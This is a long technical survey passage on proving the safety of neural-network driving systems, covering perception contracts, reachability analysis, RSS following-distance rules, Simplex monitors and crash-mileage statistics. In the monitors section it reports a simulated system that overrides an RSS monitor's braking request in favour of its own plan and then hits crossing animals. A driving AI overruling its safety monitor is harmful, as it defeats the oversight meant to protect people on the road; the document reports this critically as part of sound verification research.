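Another gap is that local robustness requires only that the network's output stay the same for images near a given sample, whether or not that output is correct. A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is robust around every sample and for every ε. Similarly, if a network misses a pedestrian in dark clothing by a wide margin, a robustness proof around that image will succeed, and it will show that the network also misses her in every image within ε. Certified accuracy avoids this problem only because someone has labelled the test images, and nobody labels the images a car records on the road.

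### Learning the input condition from examples

Cheng and colleagues worked on a network developed by Audi that reads camera images and computes the next waypoint and orientation for a car to follow. It was meant as a backup for the main perception system. One property they wanted was that the network never suggests steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right.

Since no one could write "the road bends to the right" as a formula over pixels, they trained a second, small network to recognize it. People label images as showing a right-hand bend or not. The small network, which they call a characterizer, reads the values of the neurons in one of the last layers of the Audi network and outputs 1 for a bend. Training continues until it classifies every training image correctly. The verifier then looks for a set of values n for the neurons in that layer such that

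h(n) = 1 and the steering output is far left,

where h is the characterizer. If no such n exists, the property holds. This also removes most of the scaling problem, because the verifier handles only the last few layers and the millions of pixels drop out.

We still have to choose which values n to allow. Bounds computed from all possible images are too loose, for the reason given above. Cheng and colleagues instead recorded the smallest and largest value of each neuron over the training data, such as −0.1 and 0.6, and proved the property within those ranges. In the car, a monitor must raise a warning whenever a neuron's value leaves its range. The ranges alone were often still too loose, so Cheng and colleagues also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons.

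Using data from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, researchers proved that a neural network could not suggest steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead in a right-hand bend, which is a more likely mistake, and they suspected that the network itself was at fault.

The proof assumes that a characterizer that is perfect on the training images is also perfect on all others, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Without this assumption, they give a statistical guarantee. If γ is the probability that an image shows a bend and the characterizer overlooks it, the claim holds with probability 1 − γ. This figure can make the result look stronger than it is. Suppose 5% of images show a right-hand bend and the characterizer overlooks a fifth of those. Then γ is 1% and the guarantee is 99%, although the proof leaves out one bend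 in five.

The method failed for some conditions. When Cheng and colleagues tried to characterize "there is a vehicle in the adjacent lane", the classifier did hardly better than chance. They attribute this to the late layers of a network discarding information that the output does not need. This is a serious limit for safety, because if a network does not represent a hazard, a characterizer cannot read that hazard from its neurons, and the condition cannot be stated for the network that most needs checking.

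### Putting a model in the camera's place

Another approach is to model how the camera forms images. If a function turns the vehicle's position into the image its camera would take, then X can be a set of positions, which is easy to write down.

For simple scenes, researchers can write this function by hand. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that builds a scene from triangles and computes what an ideal pinhole camera would record from each point. The verifier divides the possible camera positions into regions where the image is identical, then analyzes the network separately for each region. The scenes tested had up to 800 triangle edges, and the largest took about an hour. A later version handles whole ranges of images at once and scales substantially better, but someone still has to model every object the camera might see.

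The alternative is to learn the function. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for an aircraft taxiing by camera. (The lead author, Sydney Katz, is not the Katz of *Reluplex*.) A network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ from an image of 8 by 16 pixels, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. To replace the camera, Katz and colleagues trained a generator, a network that produces a plausible runway image for a given p and θ, on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Two further inputs, z₁ and z₂, account for differences between images with the same p and θ, such as how much of a centre-line dash is in view.

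The generator and the controller, joined end to end, form a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. Katz and colleagues divided the range of p and θ into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering command over all values of z₁ and z₂, and they used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could be in one step later. They marked the cells off the runway as failures and worked backwards, marking any cell from which the aircraft might enter a marked one. Every cell still unmarked at the end was safe. The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any position across the runway's width if its heading error is reasonably small. If its heading starts within 10 degrees of straight, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there.

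The theorem covers only the images that the generator can produce. To check how well these match the simulator's images, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image in the generator's range. The distances were mostly small but not zero, so the theorem does not strictly cover even the training images. Before the proof, the team also narrowed the range of z₁ and z₂ from ±1 to ±0.8, because extreme values often gave distorted pictures. The correction is sensible, and it shows how much the specification depends on the engineers' judgement of what looks like a runway.

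All the images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway in a simulator, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and other times of day to future work. Fremont and colleagues found that TaxiNet, a network for the same task, performed poorly at certain times of day until they retrained it on images that covered the day more evenly.

There has been progress since then, but it has not come close to a road scene at full resolution. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model mathematically the range of real images a system might meet. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) trains a generator for driving scenes, with ten extra inputs for factors such as lighting and road texture. Its images are still only 8 by 16 greyscale pixels, and the generator was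 compressed into a simpler network to reduce the computation needed for verification. One colour image from the mirror cameras in the previous section contains nearly 50,000 times as many numbers as one of these images.

The newest papers disagree about what the model should leave out. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) drops the extra inputs, so that each state of the vehicle gives exactly one image. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) criticizes a deterministic design of this kind for omitting the variation that makes camera-based systems hard to verify, and its own model restores that variation. On both of its case studies, this model reproduced unseen frames more faithfully than the earlier generators, with up to 130 times fewer parameters. Proofs about smaller models require less computation,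 and proofs about more faithful models are more relevant to the real vehicle, but the guarantee still holds only to the extent that the model matches what the camera would record.

### Contracts on perception error

Engineers can also leave the images out of the proof and assume only that perception is accurate enough. Mitra and colleagues call such an assumption a perception contract. It relates the true state s of the vehicle to the network's estimate, for instance

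|s − estimate| ≤ r.

If the gap reported to the toy braking network from the first section never exceeds the true gap by more than 2 metres, then at a true gap of 10 metres the reported gap is at most 12, and the car brakes at 3.6 metres per second squared or more. The engineer can continue from there with ordinary physics and well-tested methods for systems without neural networks.

A proof by contract has two parts. The engineer first shows that the vehicle is safe if the contract holds, which can be a rigorous theorem. The engineer must then show that the network satisfies the contract. Even the unlimited verifier could not help with this second part, because the contract refers to the true distance to the car ahead, which the pixels do not determine. A poster of a car and a real car can produce the same image at different true distances. Mitra and colleagues therefore point out that no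 one can verify a perception contract as a property of the network. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes the usual practice of comparing estimates with known true states on collected data.

A contract's bound can vary with the state instead of being a single r. Engineers can also use contracts to find the conditions in which a system is safe. For an automated landing system, researchers started with a wide set of lighting conditions and shrank it until they found a contract that both fitted the data and made the landing provably safe. The result was a range of ambient light and sun angles, which is in effect part of an operational design domain derived from a proof.

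Some recent papers replace the assumed bound with a statistical one, using a method called conformal prediction. An engineer collects 999 images with known true states and sorts the network's errors by size. The error on a new image will be no larger than the 950th smallest of these with a probability of at least 95%, provided the new image comes from the same source as the others. Because errors vary a good deal with the state of the vehicle, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides the states into regions and computes a bound for each, which gives tighter bounds than using a single one for all states.

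An error bound for a single image becomes much weaker when it is extended to a whole drive. If the chance of error is at most 5% for each image, adding the chances over 50 images gives a bound of 250%, which guarantees nothing. To keep the total to 1%, the chance per image would have to be 0.02%, and the method needs at least 4,999 calibration images to give any bound at that level. An hour's drive at ten images a second would need about 3.6 million. Tighter bounds require assumptions about how errors on successive images are related. Those errors are unlikely to be independent, because successive images of the same badly lit pedestrian look much alike, and a network that misses her once will probably miss her again.

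### How errors grow in the closed loop

The car-following controllers in published benchmarks issue ten commands a second, and each command affects the next input. To prove something about a drive, a verifier computes reachable sets. It begins with R₀, the set of all possible starting states of the vehicle, and bounds the commands the network can give for any state in R₀. Then it applies the equations of motion for one control period to every state in R₀ with every command in that range, and encloses the results in a shape simple enough to compute with. This enclosure is R₁, and the verifier repeats the process from there to get R₂, and so on. If no forbidden state lies in these sets or among the states passed through between them, no drive of that length can reach one.

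The enclosures are larger than the true sets, and each serves as the start of the next, so the excess can build up. Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and suppose that at every step the controller moves the car back by half of it:

u = −0.5x, and the new x is x + u.

A car that starts within 0.2 metres of the centre is within 0.1 metres after one step and within a fifth of a millimetre after ten. A verifier that bounds x and u separately computes that x lies between −0.2 and 0.2 and u between −0.1 and 0.1, so their sum lies between −0.3 and 0.3. Its bounds grow by half at each step instead of shrinking by half. After ten steps they extend 11.5 metres to either side of the centre, and the verifier cannot rule out that the car has left the road.

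This is the mistake that interval bounds made in the small network of the previous section, where they forgot that a and b depended on the same input. Better tools keep u tied to x and allow only a small error e in the relation. If w is the half-width of the set, and the vehicle and controller together multiply differences between states by a factor λ, each step gives

new w = λw + e.

If each step multiplies the existing error by λ = 0.5 and adds a new error e, the total error w settles at 2e, and the proof can cover any number of steps. But with λ = 1.1, an error of one centimetre per step grows to 11.6 metres after 50 steps. The verifier can reduce e by dividing the initial set R₀ into smaller parts, but it must then do a separate computation for each part.

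Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, present the eighth round of a friendly competition for such tools, which complements VNN-COMP by testing networks in closed loop. One of its 12 benchmarks is a car that follows another. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons each. It takes the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car, their relative speed, a set speed and a desired time gap, and outputs an acceleration command every 0.1 seconds. Six variables describe the state: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The cars start 79 to 100 metres apart at about 30 and 32 metres per second, and the lead car suddenly slows. A tool must prove that for the next 5 seconds, or 50 control steps, the distance stays above

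10 + 1.4v metres,

where v is the speed of the following car. All four tools in the competition proved it. JuliaReach took 0.5 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and CORA 3.2. A fourth tool, immrax, needed 0.12 seconds for a version in which the network acts continuously instead of every tenth of a second.

Closed-loop proofs of car following exist and take very little time, for a controller of about a hundred neurons that receives exact distances. No network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or more than 12 inputs, and the tools still fail on some problems. For a spacecraft docking manoeuvre with four state variables, CORA's simulated runs looked stable but its reachable set exploded, and no tool proved the property as stated. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to an unusual nonlinear safety condition. In another benchmark, a network balances a pole on a cart for 10 seconds, acting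 every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times. Only CORA succeeded, after reducing the range of each starting value to 40% of the original. For a small drone with 12 state variables, CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour, while CORA took 33 seconds.

The way a controller is trained can also make it faster to verify. The competition includes two controllers of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. One was trained on sets of states and the other, as is usual, on single points. CORA verified the first in 2.3 seconds and the second in 412 seconds.

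A camera in the loop makes the growth worse. A wide set of states produces a wide range of images, which widens the range of commands the controller might give, and this in turn widens the next set of states. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* attributes loose results to this effect. Dividing the states into small cells keeps the images within each cell similar, as in the taxiing study. But 128 divisions for each of two variables made 16,384 cells, and the same resolution for the six variables of the car-following problem would make more than four trillion.

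### What other road users may do

The lead car in that benchmark has a fixed braking command of −2, which slows it by about 2 metres per second squared, whereas an ordinary car in an emergency can brake at around 8. At that harder rate, a car travelling at 32 metres per second stops in 4 seconds and 64 metres. A follower that starts 79 metres behind and holds its speed of 30 would hit it within the 5 seconds. Avoiding the collision would depend on the network braking in time, which the theorem does not cover.

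If the lead car and all other road users may do anything that physics permits, a verifier will find a counterexample for every controller, even a perfect one, unless the car stays away from traffic. Suppose two cars approach each other in neighbouring lanes, each at 15 metres per second. A driver who swerves hard can move 1.5 metres sideways in about 0.8 seconds, during which the cars come 23 metres closer. If the oncoming driver swerves when they are 23 metres apart, the automated car can slow by only about 6 metres per second before they meet, and the other driver can follow any attempt to dodge. Cars on two-lane roads are in this position all the time.

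A useful proof must therefore assume that other road users will not do some things they could do. Fremont and colleagues recommend stating these assumptions in a contract, which lists what the designer expects of the environment and what the car must guarantee if those expectations hold. Their modelling language, Scenic, makes such assumptions explicit. In one Scenic program, a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, walks between 4 and 7 metres, hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds and continues. They simulated over 1,000 cases within these ranges and found several dozen safety violations. Tests and proofs based on this program would not cover a pedestrian who turns back or stops for ten seconds.

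Assumptions about people differ from assumptions about brakes or tyres because a manufacturer can test brakes, reject bad ones and specify a margin, but can only observe how people behave. Formal driving rules, the subject of the next section, try to define which assumptions about other road users are reasonable. This changes the property to be proved from "no crash" to something closer to "no crash that this car causes".

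The strength of a conditional proof depends on how often its condition fails. If a theorem excludes a crash whenever an assumption A holds, then

crash rate ≤ rate at which A fails.

Suppose a proof rules out crashes as long as the lead car never brakes harder than a given limit, and drivers exceed that limit once in 10,000 miles. The proof then guarantees at most 100 crashes per million miles. The true rate will be much lower, since most hard braking ends without a crash, but the proof does not show that. For this argument alone to show that the car beats a human benchmark of 4 crashes per million miles, all the assumptions together, including those about the camera, would have to fail less than once in 250,000 miles. Somebody would have to measure that failure rate on real roads, with the same statistical methods used for crashes.

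### Proofs relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes this form of proof for AI systems in general. It calls for a world model that describes mathematically how a system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that proofs concern symbols and not the physical world, that the world is too complex to model accurately enough for strong guarantees, and that no one can measure its starting conditions well enough. The first objection applies to every engineering calculation, and Dalrymple and colleagues claim safety only relative to the model. One reply to the other two is that the model doesn't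 have to be exact. A reachable set begins with a range of starting states, and a world model can allow a range of behaviours, so the proof applies to the real system as long as its actual states and behaviour fall within those ranges. This reply is convincing for the motion of a car, because engineers can bound friction and braking force. It is much weaker for cameras and pedestrians. Nobody knows how to write down a range that is sure to contain every real street image, and no car is provably safe against everything people might do. Dickson's objection therefore holds for the car as a whole, at least when the goal is an unconditional guarantee. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) aims for a probabilistic guarantee instead. It verifies a model whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within ranges, then checks the model against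 the environment in which the system will operate, and the result of each stage is probabilistic.

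## Proofs about the rules and monitors around the network

A rule about how closely one car may follow another depends only on the two cars' speeds, the gap between them, and limits on acceleration and braking. Engineers can state it without defining what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. They can therefore leave the driving network unverified and place a much smaller component between it and the car's brakes, throttle and steering. This component passes on the network's commands if they satisfy its rules and overrides them otherwise. A proof about the component can be short, and it stays valid regardless of the network's size or how often engineers retrain the network.

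### Five rules and a definition of blame

The best-known rules of this kind are called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set them out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while working at Mobileye, an Israeli company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They aim for a car that never causes a crash, because no car in traffic can rule out being hit. The rules express mathematically one interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

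The five rules are to avoid hitting the car in front, not to cut in recklessly, to treat right of way as something others give, to take care where visibility is limited, and to avoid a crash whenever possible without causing another.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the rules exact by defining two safe distances for each pair of road users, one along the lane and one across it. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short at once, so cars may drive side by side. In a dangerous situation, each road user must make a "proper response", which depends on the distance that became too short last. A car that has come too close from behind must brake, and one that has drifted towards its neighbour must stop moving sideways.

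A road user is therefore responsible for a crash if it did not make its proper response. This definition needs some refinements to agree with common sense. A car that rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind is at fault, although the other car technically hit it from behind. A driver with a green light has priority over crossing traffic but may not hit a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop. If another road user fails to respond properly, the automated car must brake harder or swerve, provided this does not breach its duties to anyone else.

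### The safe following distance

The distance along the lane comes from a worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car takes some time to respond, and may even be speeding up during that time, before it brakes at a rate that it can be relied on to reach. The safe distance is the smallest gap that still prevents contact:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B).

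Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, b is the minimum braking it applies afterward, and B is the front car's maximum braking. If the formula gives a negative value, d is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. During the response time the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It needs another 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25. The safe distance is

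10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², its braking distance falls to 36.75 metres and the safe distance to 22 metres.

The theorem holds for both values of b and doesn't show which one fits a particular car on a particular road. If engineers assume 6 and a wet surface allows only 4, a car that keeps the proven 22 metres will, in the worst case, hit the stopped car ahead at about 12 metres per second, or 44 km/h. B is even harder to determine because it depends on somebody else's car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. Choosing these values requires measurements of brakes, tyres, road surfaces and driver behaviour.

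### Why keeping the distance prevents crashes

The proof uses induction to show that each stage of the drive starts with a safe gap ahead and passes without a crash. The car sets off only when the gap is safe. It cannot crash while the gap stays safe, because a gap must become unsafe before it can close. As soon as the gap becomes unsafe, the car begins its proper response, and the definition of d ensures that this ends without contact, either with a safe gap or with the car at a standstill. A stationary car may not move off until the gap is safe again, so in both cases the next stage starts with a safe gap and the same reasoning applies.

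The reachable sets of the previous section can grow with every control step, so most of those proofs covered only a few seconds of driving. The inductive proof covers a drive of any length because each stage starts from the same condition. It also holds in traffic, where the car calculates the limit that each other road user places on its acceleration and obeys the strictest one. These limits don't conflict, because the basic responses never require a car to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that an extra rule could easily make them conflict. If a car also had to accelerate a little whenever another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

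Because roads curve, the model measures positions along and across the lane. According to *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formally verifying and testing RSS, this reduces the equations of motion to a simple linear form.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that no collisions occur if all road users follow the rules, even when some cannot see each other. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) objects that it is unrealistic to assume all drivers follow the rules exactly at all times, so the theorem has little bearing on today's roads. The guarantee for a single automated car is narrower but more useful. The automated car will not run into the car in front, provided that the car in front does not reverse or brake harder than B, and that the automated car's brakes and response time are as good as assumed.

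### What IEEE 2846 standardizes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, since these determine what a driver may assume about everyone else. IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, has taken a step in this direction with IEEE 2846, published in 2022 and amended in 2025. IEEE describes the standard as a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers must consider when they build safety-related models for automated driving systems. It concerns assumptions such as how hard the car in front may brake.

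IEEE 2846 does not require a particular driving model, and it leaves developers to find suitable values for assumptions such as how hard other cars may brake. A developer who complies with the standard has considered that braking but may still have chosen a value that is too low. A companion guide, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), describes ways to choose values for a given scenario, update them as the scene changes and validate the choice. IEEE's working group warns that following the guide does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

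### Monitors and fallback controllers

A car can hand control to another controller when danger approaches, instead of limiting the network's commands. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and its standard design is the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives. A fallback controller guarantees safety, though it may perform less well. A decision module monitors the system and switches between the two controllers.

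The proof depends on the condition for switching to the fallback controller. Let S be the set of states from which the fallback provably keeps the car safe. The network keeps control as long as every state the car could reach before the next check lies in S. Otherwise the fallback takes over while the car is still in S. By induction, the car never leaves S. RSS has the same structure, with the safe distances defining S and the proper response as the fallback.

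Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the fallback controller in the traditional design never gives control back, which in a car would end the trip at the first alarm. Their version returns control to the network and also retrains it while the system runs. Good fallback controllers are also often too complicated to verify in advance, so *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoid collisions, even though the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands.

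Stopping, the obvious fallback for a car, isn't always safe, for example on a level crossing. Fremont and colleagues list two options: a manoeuvre that protects people but may mean abandoning the trip, and a call to a human supervisor. They would let the fallback break minor rules, such as a parking ban, to satisfy critical ones.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) tested Simplex on a one-tenth-scale racing car in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*. Twenty times a second, their monitor computed the car's reachable set, which is every position it could reach in the next second under the current command. The monitor assumed the other cars would keep their speed and direction. If the car's reachable set touched an obstacle, the track boundary or another car's reachable set, a slower controller took over. The team tried three main controllers: one that followed a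 fixed path, one that steered into the widest gap, and a camera network built to NVIDIA's 2016 design. Each drove in simulation at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres per second, with and without obstacles, and with two or three opponents. The following totals come from five one-minute runs for each of these 12 combinations.

| Main controller | Runs with a collision, without Simplex | Runs with a collision, with Simplex |
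|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The monitor helped the path follower and the camera network a great deal, without any analysis of the network's weights. Collisions increased for the gap follower in Musau and colleagues' figures, although they write that its collisions also fell. All ten of the collisions it had while using Simplex occurred at the lowest speed with two opponents.

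The remaining collisions are consistent with the Simplex theorem because the experiment did not meet the theorem's conditions. Musau and colleagues had not verified their fallback controller, a cautious version of the gap follower that drove at no more than 0.3 metres per second and stopped within half a metre of an obstacle. The monitor also checked only one second ahead. When the team made it check much further ahead, the collisions disappeared, but the fallback controller drove far more of the time.

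A more recent design corrects individual commands instead of switching controllers. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) add a guard with five rules to a trained driving network without changing the network. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. Each rule limits acceleration or steering, and the guard replaces an unsafe command with the nearest one that satisfies all the limits. In simulated tests of rare situations, the guard raised the success rate by 15% and cut safety-critical collisions by up to 53%.

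Their distance rule resembles the RSS formula but leaves out acceleration during the response time. With the numbers from the worked example, it gives 35 metres instead of 40.4. The omission is reasonable if the guard prevents the car from accelerating during that time, and the guard does block the throttle when an obstacle on the path is not clearly pulling away. But the RSS theorem does not automatically cover this formula.

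A monitor also needs authority over the car. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares several monitors in simulated encounters. In one, animals cross the road and an RSS monitor requests braking, but the system scores the original plan higher and carries it out. Later braking does not prevent the collisions. In another encounter, with a pedestrian in the lane, the RSS monitor prevents a collision that occurs when the driving network runs without it. The proof of the rules assumes that the car follows them, and a system that can choose another plan over braking does not satisfy that assumption.

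### When the car misses a pedestrian

All these proofs start from a list of nearby road users with their positions and speeds. If perception misses a pedestrian, she is not on the list, so the monitor calculates no safe distance to her and requests no braking. The theorem still holds for the listed road users, but it does not protect her. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) concludes that RSS covers only the planning part of the car, and that the industry needs a comparable way to show that perception is safe enough.

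The problem is worse when the monitor depends on the network it supervises. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard uses object detections from the same network that proposes the commands, so one missed detection can cause errors in both. They reduce this risk with a second channel that uses radar to detect solid objects of any kind, including those the network was never trained to recognize.

Defenders of RSS reply that many perception errors don't matter. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the example of failing to detect an object 50 metres off the road, which doesn't change what the rules require the car to do. This leaves engineers with fewer errors to worry about, but failing to detect a pedestrian in the lane is still one of them.

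A better way to handle inaccurate measurements is to assume an error bound and add a margin. Suppose perception may overestimate the gap by up to 2 metres and the front car's speed by up to 1 metre per second. In the worked example, a front car measured at 20 metres per second may be travelling at only 19, in which case it stops in 22.6 metres instead of 25. With the 2 metres added, the car must keep a measured gap of 44.8 metres instead of 40.4. The error bound is a perception contract, which engineers still have to check against real data. Adding a margin doesn't help if the car fails to detect a pedestrian at all.

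Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose redundancy for such cases. Three subsystems, based on different technologies such as cameras, radar and lidar, each judge whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. Let p be the probability that one subsystem misses a danger in an hour of driving, and also the probability that it reports a false one. If the failures of any two subsystems are nearly independent,

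P(both fail) ≤ cp²,

where c is 1 for full independence and larger if they tend to fail together. There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of mistake, so the probability of a wrong majority is at most 6cp². The target is one dangerous mistake in a billion hours. With c = 1, each subsystem may fail about once in 77,000 hours. Engineers could then test each one on the order of 100,000 hours of recorded driving, instead of testing the whole system on a billion.

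The saving depends on c. Suppose each subsystem has a miss rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, but all the misses occur in the 1% of hours with thick fog. The rate within fog is then 10⁻³. Even if the subsystems fail independently of each other in fog, the probability that a given pair misses the same danger is

0.01 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸,

which is 100 times p². If false alarms follow the same pattern, c is 100 and the bound becomes 6 × 10⁻⁸, sixty times the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that bad weather causes different mistakes in different sensors. A camera may miss an object in fog, while lidar may report one that isn't there, and such reports would make the car slow down. This is plausible, but it is a claim about sensors and weather that the theorem takes as given. Showing from driving data alone that two subsystems almost never fail together would take billions of hours, the very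 burden that redundancy was supposed to remove.

Majority voting can also make the car miss a pedestrian, because two subsystems that fail to detect her outvote the one that does. If the car braked whenever any subsystem detected danger, it would miss fewer pedestrians but brake more often for obstacles that aren't there, and sudden braking at speed can cause a rear-end crash.

As long as its assumptions hold, the proof about the rules eliminates crashes caused by bad decisions based on correct information. It also lets engineers test perception on recordings, without a new fleet test after every change to the planner. But the probability of a crash then depends on the measured failure rates of sensors and perception networks, and how much driving is needed to bound such small rates is a statistical question.

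### Caution and blame

Strict rules can make a car too cautious to be useful. If B were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and, in the worked example, stay 65 metres behind it. More ordinary values also reduce traffic flow. If cars are 5 metres long and travel at 20 metres per second, a lane carries about 2,700 an hour when they all keep gaps of 22 metres, and about 1,600 when they all keep gaps of 40.4 metres. In dense traffic, other drivers will also move into a long gap, forcing the automated car to drop back again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that overly defensive driving confuses people and blocks traffic, and they want parameters that permit normal driving.

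Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Musau and colleagues also ran tests with their monitor set to allow for a given percentage of uncertainty in the parameters of the car's motion. When the car also had to estimate its own position, the main controller drove 77% of the time with no uncertainty in the parameters, 42% with 30% uncertainty, and less than 2% with 45%. Applied Intuition's *Overcoming Rigorous Verification Challenges in Autonomous Systems Development* (2021) similarly reports that rigorous bounds are manageable for emergency braking in a single lane, but that the safety buffer may become too large to be informative once vehicles can turn. The company sells simulation tools, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but the growth of reachable sets supports it.

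To keep the car usable, RSS lets it assume that others behave reasonably, so the car can crash without being to blame. On a motorway, for example, the vehicle ahead may hide a stationary car. An automated car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 10 metres per second squared needs 45 metres to stop, which is more than many drivers leave. RSS therefore allows the automated car to assume that the vehicle ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If that vehicle instead swerves away at the last moment, the automated car may hit the stationary one. Under RSS, the automated car is not responsible, and it is unclear who is, since the vehicle that swerved wasn't in the collision.

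The RSS rules for pedestrians have the same consequence. If someone steps onto a crossing against a red light when the car is already too close to stop, the car is not responsible. Near a parked car, an automated car may assume that no hidden child will run out. Some people would call that assumption careless outside a school, and a court might agree. The duty to avoid crashes whenever possible partly answers this objection, but it only helps when a safe manoeuvre still exists. Crash statistics that ignore fault include all these collisions, so a car could follow RSS perfectly and still crash more often than human drivers who slow down near parked cars.

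### Which companies use such layers

Waymo says that an onboard layer checks its cars' planned trajectories. This layer is a runtime monitor in the broad sense, but a company can run such a check without having proved that its rules are sufficient or that the car can always carry out the fallback. Mobileye's 2017 paper describes a driving policy that RSS constrains, which shows what the company intended then but not what its cars run today.

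Companies' work on the standard is weaker evidence that they use a proven safety model. According to IEEE (2022), Jack Weast, who was moving to a new position at Intel, had just stepped down as chair of the 2846 working group. Francesca Favaro of Waymo was acting chair and Kevin Gay of Uber was secretary. Their involvement shows that these companies cared about which assumptions a safety model should make, but it doesn't show that their cars enforced a proven model.

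## How many miles it takes to support a claim about crashes

A fleet that has driven n miles without a fatal crash may be safe, or it may have been lucky. The longer the record, the less luck can explain it. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate of r per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is

P(no crash) = e^(−rn).

This falls to 5% when rn = −ln(0.05), or about 3. A fleet with a higher rate would have crashed at least once with a probability of more than 95%. With 95% confidence, therefore,

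r < −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the RAND Corporation, applied this formula to driverless cars. In 2013, traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 test cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles.

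The number of miles required depends on the confidence level. At 50%, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, 64 million miles would be enough, while 99% would require about 420 million. The number also depends on whether one counts deaths or fatal crashes. The blog Driverless Future argued in 2016 for counting fatal crashes, because the number of people who die in a crash depends on much besides the driver. In the figures it used, 35,091 people died in 32,166 crashes, so counting crashes would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 300 million.

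### Why small improvements need billions of miles

A real fleet will eventually have fatal crashes, and its fatality rate can then be estimated from the number of deaths. A count of x random events typically varies by about √x, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96/√x as a share of the count. Reducing that margin to 20% requires 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

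Kalra and Paddock's third figure is for a fleet whose true death rate is 20% below that of human drivers. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is lower takes 11 billion miles if the test has a statistical power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The figure of 5 billion miles, which other authors often quote from the study, is for the same test at 50% power. After that many miles, a fleet that really was 20% safer would have an even chance of failing to show it.

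These distances depend on how large the improvement is compared with chance variation. If human drivers would have had E deaths over the same miles, a fleet with a death rate lower by a fraction A would have A × E fewer deaths. Chance moves the count by roughly √E. The improvement can be distinguished from chance only if A × E is two or three times √E, so E must be about 6/A², and detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many miles.

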